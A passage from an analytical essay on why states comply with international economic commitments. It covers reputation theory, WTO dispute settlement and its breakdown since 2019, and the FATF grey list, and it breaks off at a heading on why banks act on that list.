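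Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a model that allows for hidden traits but assumes less about how they are distributed. They tried 153 combinations of assumptions and kept the one that fitted best. They estimate that signing changed the behaviour of signatories by 5.9 points and would have changed that of non-signatories by 10.5 points. This suggests that the states with the most to change tend not to sign.

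| Study | Treatment of selection | Fall in the chance of restrictions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured conditions | 18 points in a typical case, 27 at the peak | About five years after the last restriction |
| von Stein | Models hidden traits | 13 points | One year after the last restriction |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24.2 points | Measured only to the year after signature |
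| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden traits with fewer assumptions | 5.9 points | About ten years after signature |

The lowest figure is probably the best estimate, because it allows for unmeasured traits without the fault in von Stein's model. It is about an eighth of the 50-point gap in the raw data. However, it assumes that the number of neighbours that have signed affects a country's restrictions only by making that country more likely to sign. This is hard to reconcile with Simmons's finding that governments imitate their neighbours' restrictions. On this evidence, the promise has a small but lasting effect, and reputation is one plausible reason.

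### Several reputations, and several governments

Guzman's theory of compliance assumes that a state which breaks one promise will find others harder to make. George Downs, who had argued in the 1990s that deep agreements need penalties, questioned this with Michael Jones in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002). They argue that a state has several reputations, in different fields and with different partners. After a breach, other governments have reason to trust the state less only on agreements that similar pressures could make harder to keep and that it values no more than the one it broke. A country that blocks foreign payments during a currency crisis will worry its bondholders, but its neighbours have little reason to expect it to abandon a fisheries treaty, and even less to expect it to desert a military alliance on which its survival depends.

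This affects L, the size of the loss in the p × q × L test. Suppose a state has five agreements, each worth 20 to it, and would gain 50 by breaking one. If the breach is certain to end all five, the state would lose 100, so it complies. If only the broken agreement is at risk, the state would lose at most 20, so it goes ahead with the breach. A reputation limited to one field can still deter breaches if that field is valuable enough, as access to foreign capital is for many governments.

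In *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), the legal scholar Rachel Brewster asks whose reputation is at stake when a state breaks a rule. If it belongs to the government in office, a new government starts afresh, and a leader who expects to lose power soon has little to protect. If it belongs to the state, much of the damage from a breach falls on later governments. Either way, the people who decide whether to break a rule may not bear most of the loss.

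Some evidence suggests she is right to separate the two. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Grieco, Gelpi and Warren find that the effect of signing Article VIII depends on whether the government has since moved to the left or right. Investors make the distinction too, since the Argentine peso fell after Macri's primary defeat in 2019, before the opposition had taken office. But the effect that Braumoeller and colleagues find lasts ten years, longer than most governments, and part of it may come from a lasting national reputation. Simmons suggests a more practical reason, that officials dismantle the systems for controlling payments and businesses come to rely on unrestricted payments.

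### When publicity should change conduct

A public report puts pressure on a government only if its readers include someone who can make the government better or worse off, as banks can when a public list names a country as a money-laundering risk. The standard must be clear enough for those readers to recognise a breach, and the government must need something from them. In the test, a clear standard raises p, the chance of detection. Readers who are able and willing to act raise q, the chance of a penalty, and L depends on how much the government needs them.

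Article VIII does fairly well on all of these. A country either restricts payments or it doesn't. Exporters and lenders can take their business elsewhere, and a government short of foreign currency can't easily replace them. Trade restrictions are also fairly easy to identify, and the governments that attend a WTO review can respond through their own trade policies. The IMF's budget advice is harder to use this way, because observers can disagree about how fast a country should cut its deficit, and the treaty asks only for best efforts on domestic policy.

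Even clear advice has little influence on a government that doesn't depend on the people who read it. During the debt-ceiling dispute of 2011, investors kept lending to the United States at low interest rates. A small country that depends on foreign lenders has more reason to worry about a critical report, and it may also want to stay on good terms with the IMF in case it needs a loan. If such a country follows the advice, the prospect of IMF money may explain its behaviour just as well as concern for its reputation does.

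## WTO rulings from 1995 to 2019: why states usually complied

Unlike a Trade Policy Review, a formal WTO complaint can lead to a penalty. From 1995 until December 2019, when appeals ended, a member that thought another was breaking trade rules could get a binding ruling and, if the loser ignored it, permission to retaliate. Most governments that lost a case eventually changed the disputed measure.

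### From complaint to retaliation

Only governments can bring complaints, so a company that has lost sales abroad must persuade its own government to act. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the steps. The complaining government first requests consultations, which are confidential. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists from countries not involved in the case. The panel hears both sides and decides whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Until 2019 either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. This was a standing group of seven, three of whom heard each case.

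A ruling becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, adopts it. Losing governments no longer have the veto they had under GATT, because the body adopts a ruling unless every member present agrees not to. The winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favour, which Reich (2017) notes in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* almost never happens. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and authorising retaliation.

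The losing government has 30 days to tell the other members what it intends to do. If it can't comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time" to do so. This should not normally exceed 15 months, and an arbitrator sets it if the two sides can't agree. If they disagree about whether the government's changes go far enough, a compliance panel decides, with the original panellists where possible. If the period runs out and the measure is still in place, the two sides negotiate over compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, though the loser doesn't have to offer any. After 20 days without a deal, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate.

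The winner of a case should first retaliate in the same sector as the breach, with all goods counting as one sector. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can retaliate under a different agreement (cross-retaliation), for example by ceasing to protect the loser's copyrights. If the loser objects to the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal. Even when everyone keeps to the timetable, a case with an appeal takes more than two and a half years from the first request to retaliation.

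### A penalty no larger than the harm

Retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm the breach does to the winner, and must stop once the loser complies. It also applies only to the future, so nobody compensates exporters for sales they lost while the case was running. Reich argues that a government therefore gains by delaying.

Suppose a tariff is worth 100 a year to a government because it wins votes in steel towns, and costs foreign exporters 120 a year. The case takes two and a half years. If the government removes the tariff just before retaliation begins, it has gained 250 and lost nothing. If it keeps the tariff after that, it gains 100 a year but loses 120 through retaliation. Its best course is therefore to break the rule, lose the case and comply at the deadline. The penalty is large enough to enforce the ruling but doesn't deter the original breach. If the tariff were worth 150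 a year to the government, the penalty wouldn't enforce the ruling either.

The WTO bases the penalty on the victim's loss, but Downs and colleagues think it has to match the violator's gain, which can be a very different amount.

But there are reasons for the cap. Governments know that they will sometimes come under pressure to protect an industry, and may accept deeper commitments if the penalty for breaking one is predictable. The cap also restrains powerful members. Before 1995, the United States judged for itself who had broken trade rules and imposed its own sanctions. According to Brewster and Chilton's *Supplying Compliance*, European governments and Japan accepted a stronger court partly to end this practice.

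Retaliation doesn't put the winning state back where it was, because its own importers and consumers pay more and the exporters who lost sales get nothing. A common defence of capped retaliation is that it restores the balance of trade concessions between the two sides, but Spamann disputes this in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*.

### The compliance record

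Many complaints never reached a ruling. Members filed 518 between 1995 and the end of 2016, not counting follow-up complaints about compliance, and Reich finds that roughly a fifth ended in an agreed solution. *Beyond Retaliation* (Taylor, 2017) reports that about 27 per cent had not got past consultations by September 2017. Some of the complaining governments had probably settled quietly and others had given up. Demand for rulings remained strong, with 38 new disputes in 2018 (WTO, *Dispute settlement*, 2019).

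Complainants nearly always won the cases that went to a ruling. In *Legalization and Compliance*, Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022) found that respondents won only 17 of the 175 rulings in disputes from 1995 to 2015. How often respondents complied with the other 158 depends on how compliance is defined.

| Study | Cases | What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich | 141 disputes with a violation, 1995–2015 | The winner never asked to retaliate | About 81% |
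| Kucik and colleagues | 158 adverse rulings, 1995–2015 | The loser changed its policy by the deadline | 46–48% |
| Brewster and Chilton | 37 American defeats | The United States had fully complied by early 2012 | 65% |

The first two rates can both be right if many governments comply late. Deadlines fell on average 335 days after the final ruling, while governments took an average of 485 days to change their policy. Reich assumes that a winner who doesn't ask to retaliate is satisfied. A small country may stay silent because it sees no point in asking, which would make his figure too high. But he also counts cases as failures when the government complied after a request.

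Of the 36 compliance panels that had reported by the end of 2016, 33 found that the losing state had not fully complied, and 21 of those cases went on to a request for retaliation. Reich concludes that governments often use these proceedings to delay compliance. But winners ask for a compliance panel only when they are dissatisfied, so these cases are harder than most.

The United States was the target of 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate between 1995 and 2015, and the European Union of six. Of the 52 complainants that had won against developing countries, only one asked to retaliate. Yet Kucik and colleagues find that the United States met its deadlines about as often as the average member. The European Union met them in only 7 of 28 cases and Japan in one of six, while India met them in all five of its cases and South Korea in six of seven. The United States stands out for how often winning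 complainants asked to retaliate against it, which may partly reflect who was suing it, since the European Union, Canada and Japan can all credibly threaten retaliation.

Few disputes led to retaliation. Taylor studied the eleven that had gone through the retaliation stage by 2017, and the winners raised trade barriers in only four. Two of those four ended when the United States changed its law. In the other two, the European Union endured years of retaliation over its ban on hormone-treated beef and its rules on banana imports, then negotiated settlements that left the breach in place. The largest award of the period came in October 2019, when the United States won the right to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European goods a year over subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus, and it raised tariffs within weeks.

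### Steel: a threat that arrived on time

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel. He imposed them as a safeguard, a temporary barrier that WTO rules permit when a surge in imports seriously harms a domestic industry. The European Union and seven other members complained, and in November 2003 the Appellate Body confirmed that the tariffs broke the rules.

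The European Union had already drawn up a list of American exports, worth about $2.2 billion a year, on which it would raise tariffs. American exporters would have lost less than that, but the losses would have been politically awkward because the list included citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas, and Bush faced re-election the following year. The WTO's rules on safeguards also allowed the European Union to act within days of the ruling's adoption, without waiting for a compliance period and arbitration, so a penalty for non-compliance was almost certain.

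Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003, after about 20 months, and said that they had served their purpose. The timing suggests that the European threat mattered, but American manufacturers that used steel had also opposed the tariffs from the start because they raised costs, and Bush didn't need Congress to agree to end them. The foreign steelmakers got no compensation for the 20 months.

### Cotton: paying to keep a subsidy

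Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies began in the same year as the steel dispute and lasted until 2014. As Taylor recounts, Brazil challenged four programmes, including payments to farmers when prices fell and guarantees that helped foreign buyers get credit. The Appellate Body ruled for Brazil in 2005. The United States abolished one programme, changed the credit guarantees and left the other two alone. In 2008 the Appellate Body confirmed that these changes weren't enough. Congress brought back the abolished programme that year, and the arbitrators later decided they couldn't count it because it postdated the case.

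In one of its requests, Brazil had asked to retaliate by $2.2 billion a year, while the United States thought the limit should be $22.8 million. In 2009 the arbitrators set a fixed annual sum of $147.3 million for the payments to farmers, plus a variable sum for the credit guarantees. Brazil put the total for 2010 at $829 million. It planned to apply $591 million of this to goods and the rest to services and intellectual property, which threatened American companies that had nothing to do with cotton.

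Brazil never carried out its threat to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year, equal to the fixed part of the award, into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers until Congress passed a new farm law. It stopped paying in 2013. Under a final settlement in October 2014, the United States paid another $300 million, limited some support for cotton and agreed to new terms for the credit guarantees, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. Three full years of payments plus the final sum come to about $740 million, less than one year of the retaliation Brazil had planned.

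| | Steel | Cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change the policy | The president | Mainly Congress |
| Threat | About $2.2 billion of exports | About $829 million in 2010 |
| Time from complaint to end | 21 months | 12 years |
| Result | The United States removed the tariffs | The United States paid and kept some subsidies |

The cotton settlement suited both governments. Brazil's farmers received money, which tariffs on American goods would not have given them, and American farmers kept much of their support. But other cotton-growing countries got no share of the money, including Benin and Chad, which had joined the case as third parties because American subsidies lowered the price their farmers received. A dispute can therefore be counted as resolved when the winner is satisfied but part of the breach remains.

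### What a small state can do

Brazil could make a credible threat because it buys a lot from the United States, but Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, could not. In 2003 it brought a complaint that American law shut out its online gambling companies, and it won. Antigua claimed $3.443 billion a year in lost trade, but arbitrators set the figure at $21 million, as Brewster and Chilton note. Higher tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans with no noticeable effect on American exporters. Antigua could in theory have suspended American copyrights instead, but Taylor found the dispute still unresolved in 2017 because Antigua was unable to use its right to retaliate. Ecuador had a similar problem in its banana dispute with the European Union.

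Small states can at least get a ruling that a large opponent can't block. They can also join forces with other states, as when eleven members complained about the Byrd Amendment, an American law of 2000 that gave the revenue from certain import duties to the companies that had requested the duties. When the European Union, Canada, Mexico and Japan raised tariffs on American goods to press for repeal, they also served the interests of Chile, another complainant.

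Many small states never file complaints at the WTO. By May 2017 no country in Reich's low-income group had filed one, and countries with larger economies tended to file more. Litigation is expensive, and research cited by Reich found that donors tended to cut aid to countries that brought cases against them. Israel is rich but has never filed a complaint, and Reich thinks it would be very reluctant to sue its main trading partners, the United States and the European Union. The compliance figures leave out breaches that went unchallenged for such reasons.

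### What predicts compliance

Brewster and Chilton studied the 37 American defeats and found that compliance depended on whether Congress had to act. When it did, the chance of non-compliance was 42 to 63 percentage points higher, depending on the other factors they allowed for. They found no clear link between compliance and the value of American exports to the complaining country. If fear of retaliation drove compliance, the United States should have complied more often when the winner was an important customer.

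They think this is because a president can act faster and cares more about relations with other governments, while members of Congress may win votes by defying a foreign court. Political donations from the affected industry made no measurable difference. The sample is small, though, and Chilton later wrote in *Veto Players and Compliance with International Law* that it was very hard to draw definite conclusions from it.

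Lauren Peritz extended the idea to other countries. She studied veto points, the institutions and parties whose agreement a government needs to change a policy. For each dispute, she built a comparison from other trade flows to estimate how much of the product the losing country would have imported without the ruling. If actual imports rose above that level, she inferred that the country had complied. Countries with more veto points complied less. Her dissertation, *Why Comply*, also found that their disputes lasted longer.

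The same divisions make a country's promises more believable because they make it harder for a government to reverse a tariff cut, but they also make it harder to remove a trade barrier once it is in place. Squatrito, reviewing Peritz's *Delivering on Promises* (2022), praises the evidence but doubts that it shows deliberate cheating. A government that fights a case to the end may believe in its legal position, or it may want to comply but be unable to get a law through parliament. Veto points could support either Downs and colleagues or Chayes and Chayes in their older dispute.

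A study of 158 cases by Kucik and colleagues complicates both findings. Governments that needed new legislation were only slightly less likely to comply on time, and the difference could have been due to chance. Relative size mattered more. A respondent with 90% of the two sides' combined GDP was about 35 percentage points less likely to meet its deadline than one with 10%. The share of a respondent's exports that went to the complainant, a more direct measure of what it stood to lose from retaliation, made no clear difference. Large states may therefore comply less often because they are harder to put under any kind of pressure, and not just because they can absorb more retaliation.

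Another test of the system is whether rulings increase trade. Bechtel and Sattler (2015) estimated that a complainant's exports to the losing country in the affected sector rose by about $10.5 billion in the three years after a panel ruling. Countries that joined the case as third parties gained about as much as the complainant. Small states can therefore benefit from a case without paying for it, although the cotton settlement shows that they don't always. But Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016) looked at the disputed products themselves and found little sign that disputes raised imports overall. The evidence that governments change their policies is therefore stronger than the evidence that trade recovers.

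Rulings may also work by prompting people at home who would gain from compliance to push for it, as American steel users did. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) summarises Stephen Chaudoin's objection that those who would lose also fight back. A ruling against a tariff alerts the protected industry as well as its customers, so the effect depends on which side is stronger. In a 2014 article, Chaudoin argued that governments therefore time their complaints for when voters in the other country are likely to oppose protection and an election is near.

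### How much of this is reputation?

The WTO is often listed among organisations that rely on reputation, but this describes its Trade Policy Reviews better than its dispute system, where a ruling that publicly confirms a breach also starts the process that can lead to retaliation. Taylor argues that all respondents comply knowing that retaliation is possible, including those that no one has threatened.

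Compliance was only weakly linked to the complainant's importance as a customer. This is evidence against retaliation as the main explanation, but it isn't direct evidence for reputation. Brewster and Chilton suggest that outside pressure may be much the same in every case, which would raise compliance generally without explaining why states comply with some rulings and not others. Such pressure could come from concern for reputation, or from the self-interest of governments that bring many cases themselves and so have reason to keep the system working.

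The Byrd Amendment shows how little publicity alone may achieve. The United States missed its end-of-2003 deadline for repealing the law, and Congress voted for repeal only after four WTO members had begun to retaliate in 2005. Because of a transition clause, American companies were still receiving money under the law in 2016. Losing governments have to file regular progress reports, but these often contain no information about plans to comply, and nobody at the WTO follows them up. WTO members also continue to review compliance at meetings even after they have authorised retaliation. Taylor reports that members made 1,013 statements at these meetings about the delays in this dispute.

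Publicity also does less harm to a government that can plausibly say the judges were wrong. Kucik and colleagues counted how often the Appellate Body applied an earlier decision to a new area of law, which some members saw as inventing obligations they had never accepted. The predicted rate of on-time compliance was 51 per cent for rulings that never did this and 23 per cent for rulings that did it about seven times. A 2008 ruling against an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties was especially unpopular in Washington. Kucik reports in *The Crisis in Geneva* that American compliance fell from 65 to 46 per cent after that ruling. Later cases may have been harder for other reasons, so the ruling may not have caused the fall.

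Concern for reputation probably also encourages compliance, since many governments comply with rulings won by opponents who could hardly hurt them. But no study has measured how much it contributes, and the cases where a powerful government resisted suggest that it has little effect when an important domestic industry is at stake. Compliance with rulings also does not show that members obey trade rules in general. Governments worldwide adopted more than 12,000 protectionist policies between 2009 and 2020, but members filed only 220 disputes in that time.

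## The WTO since December 2019: rulings that can be blocked

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO case has usually been able to stop the ruling from becoming binding, because the United States has left the Appellate Body without members. Before then, a losing government could only delay the result.

Governments appoint the Appellate Body's members by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States has blocked every replacement since 2017, under both Trump and Biden. Three members must hear each appeal, but as terms ran out, the number fell to one in December 2019 and to zero a year later.

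Panels still hear cases, but WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore file an appeal that nobody will hear. The report then never becomes binding, so there is no deadline for compliance and no right to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

A government that would once have removed an illegal tariff by the deadline to avoid retaliation can now appeal and keep the tariff indefinitely, because the appeal reduces q, the chance of a penalty, to almost zero.

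### The American complaints

*Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a review by Japan's trade ministry (METI), lists the main American objections. Appeals took longer than the 90 days the rules allow, and some judges kept hearing cases after their terms ended. Judges also gave opinions on questions they didn't need to settle, reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws, and treated their own past rulings as precedents. The United States argues that in doing so they created obligations no government had accepted.

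One long-running US complaint is that the Appellate Body ruled against zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that the United States says the WTO agreements never banned. Suppose a foreign company charges 100 for a product at home and sells it twice in the United States, at 90 and at 110. On average it isn't dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first sale as 10 of dumping and the second as zero rather than minus 10, so it finds average dumping of 5. The United States also thinks the Appellate Body defined "public body" in a way that favours economies such as China's, where the state owns many of the companies that supply cheap materials to industry.

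Most other governments were willing to meet part of the criticism. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drew on 12 proposals from members to draft rules on deadlines, expired terms, advisory opinions and precedent. A large majority of members supported the draft, but the United States rejected it because nobody had explained why the Appellate Body had departed from the existing rules or how members would make it follow the new ones. The objection is reasonable, but the United States has offered little in place of Walker's draft. A paper it circulated on the subject in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

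In 2022 ministers set a 2024 deadline for restoring the system, and they missed it. After about 170 hours of talks between May and December 2024, negotiators had provisional texts on narrow points such as the 90-day limit. They still disagreed about whether the appeal body should be permanent and whether the losing party should have an automatic right to appeal. A Trade β Blog review in September 2026 identified no movement since then.

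On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members and for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States again refused and pointed to 56 examples of overreach that it had listed in October (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Colombia replied that members have a legal duty to fill the vacancies and that talks about reform don't suspend that duty.

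### How often governments block rulings

Panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, found that governments blocked 18 of them by appealing to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and that the government accused of the breach filed 17 of those appeals. The United States filed eight of the 18 and India three. In five of the 25 disputes, the two sides had agreed in advance to send any appeal to arbitration, so all 18 blocked reports came from the other 20.

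Governments also appealed about 90 per cent of reports in the years before the collapse, but those appeals ended in a ruling. By the end of March 2025, METI counted 26 appeals into the void, of which the parties had since resolved only two. At least two more followed. The European Union and Indonesia both appealed a report in November 2025, and in early 2026 the United States appealed a report in China's favour on American tax credits, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Two Japanese cases against India, over technology tariffs and steel, were still stuck at the appeal stage in June 2026 (METI (2026)).

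Governments have also brought far fewer cases, as METI shows by comparing the five years on either side of the collapse.

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that went to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or lapsed | 11 | 20 |

The comparison exaggerates the fall in complaints, because members filed 38 in 2018 alone, many of them about that year's American steel tariffs. But the new rate of fewer than eight a year is still less than a third of the WTO's average of 24 over its first 25 years. The rise in settlements is less impressive than it looks, since some of those disputes began before 2020 and the figure includes cases that the complainant abandoned.

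Complaints recovered a little, from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The recovery seems not to have lasted. The WTO numbers its disputes in order. One from 2025 is number 643, and a complaint on which Brazil held talks in September 2026 is number 646, so members filed at most two others in 2026 before that one.

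Compliance rates for these years can't be compared with earlier ones, because a government has no deadline to comply with a blocked report. The old procedure still works when the losing government accepts the report. In 2026 Indonesia asked to retaliate against the European Union in a dispute over biofuels, and the EU objected (EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026)). Indonesia had itself blocked a ruling that the EU had won over raw materials, so a government that accepts a ruling can face retaliation from one that has blocked a ruling against it.

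### An appeal court for the willing

In April 2020, 19 members, counting the European Union as one, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised not to appeal into the void against each other and to use arbitration instead, which the WTO's dispute rules allow when both sides agree. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. The procedures address several American complaints by calling for an award within 90 days and limiting it to the legal questions needed to resolve the dispute. An award has the same force as an ordinary WTO ruling, so the winner can eventually ask to retaliate.

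The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that the scheme has 62 members, counting EU states separately, and that they account for 60.4 per cent of world trade. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil belong, but the United States and India do not. Members can still appeal into the void in disputes with non-members, as the EU did in its 2025 dispute with Indonesia. When Indonesia expressed disappointment, the EU replied that it had repeatedly offered arbitration and Indonesia had never accepted (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026)).

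The first award under the arrangement came in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over duties on frozen chips, and took 76 days. Arbitrators had already used similar procedures that July in a case between the EU and Turkey, which isn't part of the arrangement.

A July 2025 award against China was a harder test. Chinese courts had threatened heavy fines against owners of patents essential to standards, such as those for mobile phones, if they sued abroad. JD Supra's *EU v China* explains that the arbitrators reversed key parts of a panel's reasoning and found that this policy broke the WTO's rules on intellectual property. By April 2026 China had announced it was withdrawing the policy. Because the policy was unwritten, its withdrawal is hard to verify, and EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit* (2026) notes that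 the European Commission is still monitoring China's conduct.

Most disputes end without an award. By March 2025, governments had agreed to use these procedures in 13 disputes. They settled or dropped five, accepted the panel's report in four, and took two to an award, while two were pending. One of the four gives unusually good evidence that a ruling can change policy. China had imposed duties on stainless steel from Japan, the EU, Indonesia and South Korea. Japan sued, joined the arrangement in March 2023 and won in June. China didn't appeal, and in July 2024 it removed the duties on Japanese steel but kept them on steel from the other three. General concern for its reputation is unlikely to explain why China treated Japan differently.

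China also lifted its duties on Australian barley and wine after Australia sued under the arrangement. METI credits the proceedings, but relations between the two governments were also improving at the time. The selection problem affects the whole arrangement too, since the governments that join are those most willing to accept rulings.

The EU and Brazil have changed their own laws to deal with outsiders. A 2021 regulation lets the EU retaliate if an opponent blocks a ruling and refuses arbitration. Brazil's 2022 law lets it retaliate 60 days after giving notice. These laws restore some of the threat of retaliation, but only for economies large enough to hurt an opponent by retaliating.

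### Tariffs outside the rules

In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on imports from nearly every country, at rates that varied by country. WTO rules normally require a member to charge all other members the same tariff and to keep it below an agreed ceiling, but these rules no longer did much to constrain the United States, the world's largest importer.

China and Canada responded with tariffs of their own in 2025, without waiting for a ruling. The EU and Japan negotiated, and Japan accepted a baseline tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports to the United States, according to World Trade Scanner's *Japan Focuses on Five Segments in Economic Security Act*. Japan made an exception for the United States but did not abandon the rules in its trade with everyone else, and nearly 80 per cent of its imports still entered duty-free on the WTO's equal terms.

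Canada, China and Brazil also complained to the WTO. Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the American tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on two newer American duties, of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States had imposed them under Section 301 of its Trade Act, the law behind many of the unilateral sanctions that the WTO's dispute system was supposed to end. The United States objected to the request, which a respondent can do only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. The United States could then block an unfavourable report by appealing it. A favourable report would still be useful to Brazil, because its 2022 law would let it retaliate on the basis of the panel's finding.

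### A partial natural experiment

The trade rules, the policy reviews and the panels are all still in place. Panels still announce publicly when a government has broken the rules, so the damage to that government's reputation should be about the same as before. But authorised retaliation is less likely, because a losing government can now avoid it by appealing.

Losing governments with no arbitration agreement blocked 18 out of 20 reports by appealing. This suggests that concern for reputation is not enough to make most governments accept a report, and that the prospect of a binding ruling had been much of the reason they complied. But a government may appeal and still change its policy later. The United States also made nearly half of these appeals, which may do little harm to its reputation because it openly rejects the system it is blocking.

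Reputation may explain some of the restraint that remains. Members of the interim arrangement gave up an easy way to escape rulings against them. Pahis offers a more self-interested reason, that a government defending a case now may later bring one. A government that expects to do both gains from a system that binds both sides.

The fall in complaints is harder to interpret. The pandemic disrupted trade and government business in 2020 and 2021. The United States and China, which had both used the system heavily, increasingly fought over trade with tariffs and export controls. Governments also have less reason to spend years on a case if the other side can block the result. That risk didn't deter every government, since 14 of the 22 complaints filed from 2020 to 2022 involved at least one government outside the interim arrangement.

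The loss of enforcement did not clearly cause the 2025 tariffs. They came more than five years after appeals had stopped, and the United States had imposed broad steel tariffs in 2002 and 2018, while the Appellate Body was still working. But a binding ruling helped end the 2002 tariffs, and by 2025 complainants could no longer count on getting one against the United States.

### The veto that the founders left in place

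When governments created the WTO, they ended the losing side's power to veto a ruling but kept every member's power to veto the appointment of judges. One member could therefore disable enforcement without changing any rule or persuading any other member.

Consensus produces similar deadlocks in the WTO's other work. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 failed to agree on a general declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). They adopted a few smaller decisions, including one on fisheries subsidies, and sent a plan for reforming the WTO back to Geneva. They also failed to extend a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions such as downloads. The United States blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 (USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026)), while the campaign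 group Third World Network blamed the United States for the conference's failure. In October the WTO's General Council ended another meeting without decisions, and the ban remained lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

In Yaoundé, 66 members again went ahead without the rest, announcing interim arrangements to bring their own e-commerce agreement into force (IISD). As with appeals, such a group can apply rules among its own members but can't bind the states that stay out.

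To keep one member from blocking enforcement, a body therefore has to protect every step that enforcement depends on, including appointments. Judges could stay in office until members agree on successors, or members could vote when consensus fails. Either rule would have kept the Appellate Body running after 2019, but the United States could still have ignored its rulings, stopped paying its contributions or left.

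Blocking appointments was also one of the few ways the United States could put pressure on judges who, in its view, had exceeded their powers, since other members had little reason to overturn interpretations that favoured them. If the WTO had offered an easier way to correct a disputed interpretation, the United States would have had a weaker case for shutting down the whole court.

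## The Financial Action Task Force: how a public list changes what banks do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, has never issued binding rulings. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 without a treaty. It has no money to lend, and only about 40 countries and regional organisations are full members. Yet more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies that work in the same way. Its reviews resemble those of the IMF and the WTO, but it also publishes a list of countries that do badly. Banks read the list, and moving money across borders may then become slower and more expensive for people and firms in a listed country.

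### From evaluation to list

FATF's forty recommendations tell governments, among other things, to make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes and to require banks to check who their customers are. Experts from other countries assess each government's performance in a mutual evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the procedure. A team of about five, including legal, financial and law enforcement specialists, studies the country's laws and statistics and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, member governments discuss the team's report and settle its final wording. The report grades the country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately grades how well they work in practice.

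A country with too many failing grades becomes eligible for the grey list, but it first gets time to improve. Iraq's report dates from November 2024, and FATF didn't list the country until June 2026. FATF's *grey list* (2026) sets out an action plan for each country, which its government has agreed to carry out by set dates. Iraq's plan has nine points, such as prosecuting more money launderers and detecting informal money-transfer businesses. Once a government has substantially completed its plan, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms are real and likely to last. Monaco joined the list in June 2024, qualified for a visit in June 2026 and came off in October. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines, but FATF has only encouraged it to continue with the plan.

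The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

FATF updates both lists three times a year. Regulators pass the changes on to the firms they supervise, as the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs did in *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025) and in its notices of February and June 2026. The grey list shrank from 24 jurisdictions to 18 over four meetings.

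| Meeting | Added to the grey list | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia |
| October 2026 | None | Bulgaria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ivory Coast, Monaco |

Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco had spent between two and four years on the grey list when they left it in October 2026. South Africa and Nigeria spent 32 months on it after FATF added them in February 2023, as recorded in Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

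### Why banks act on the list

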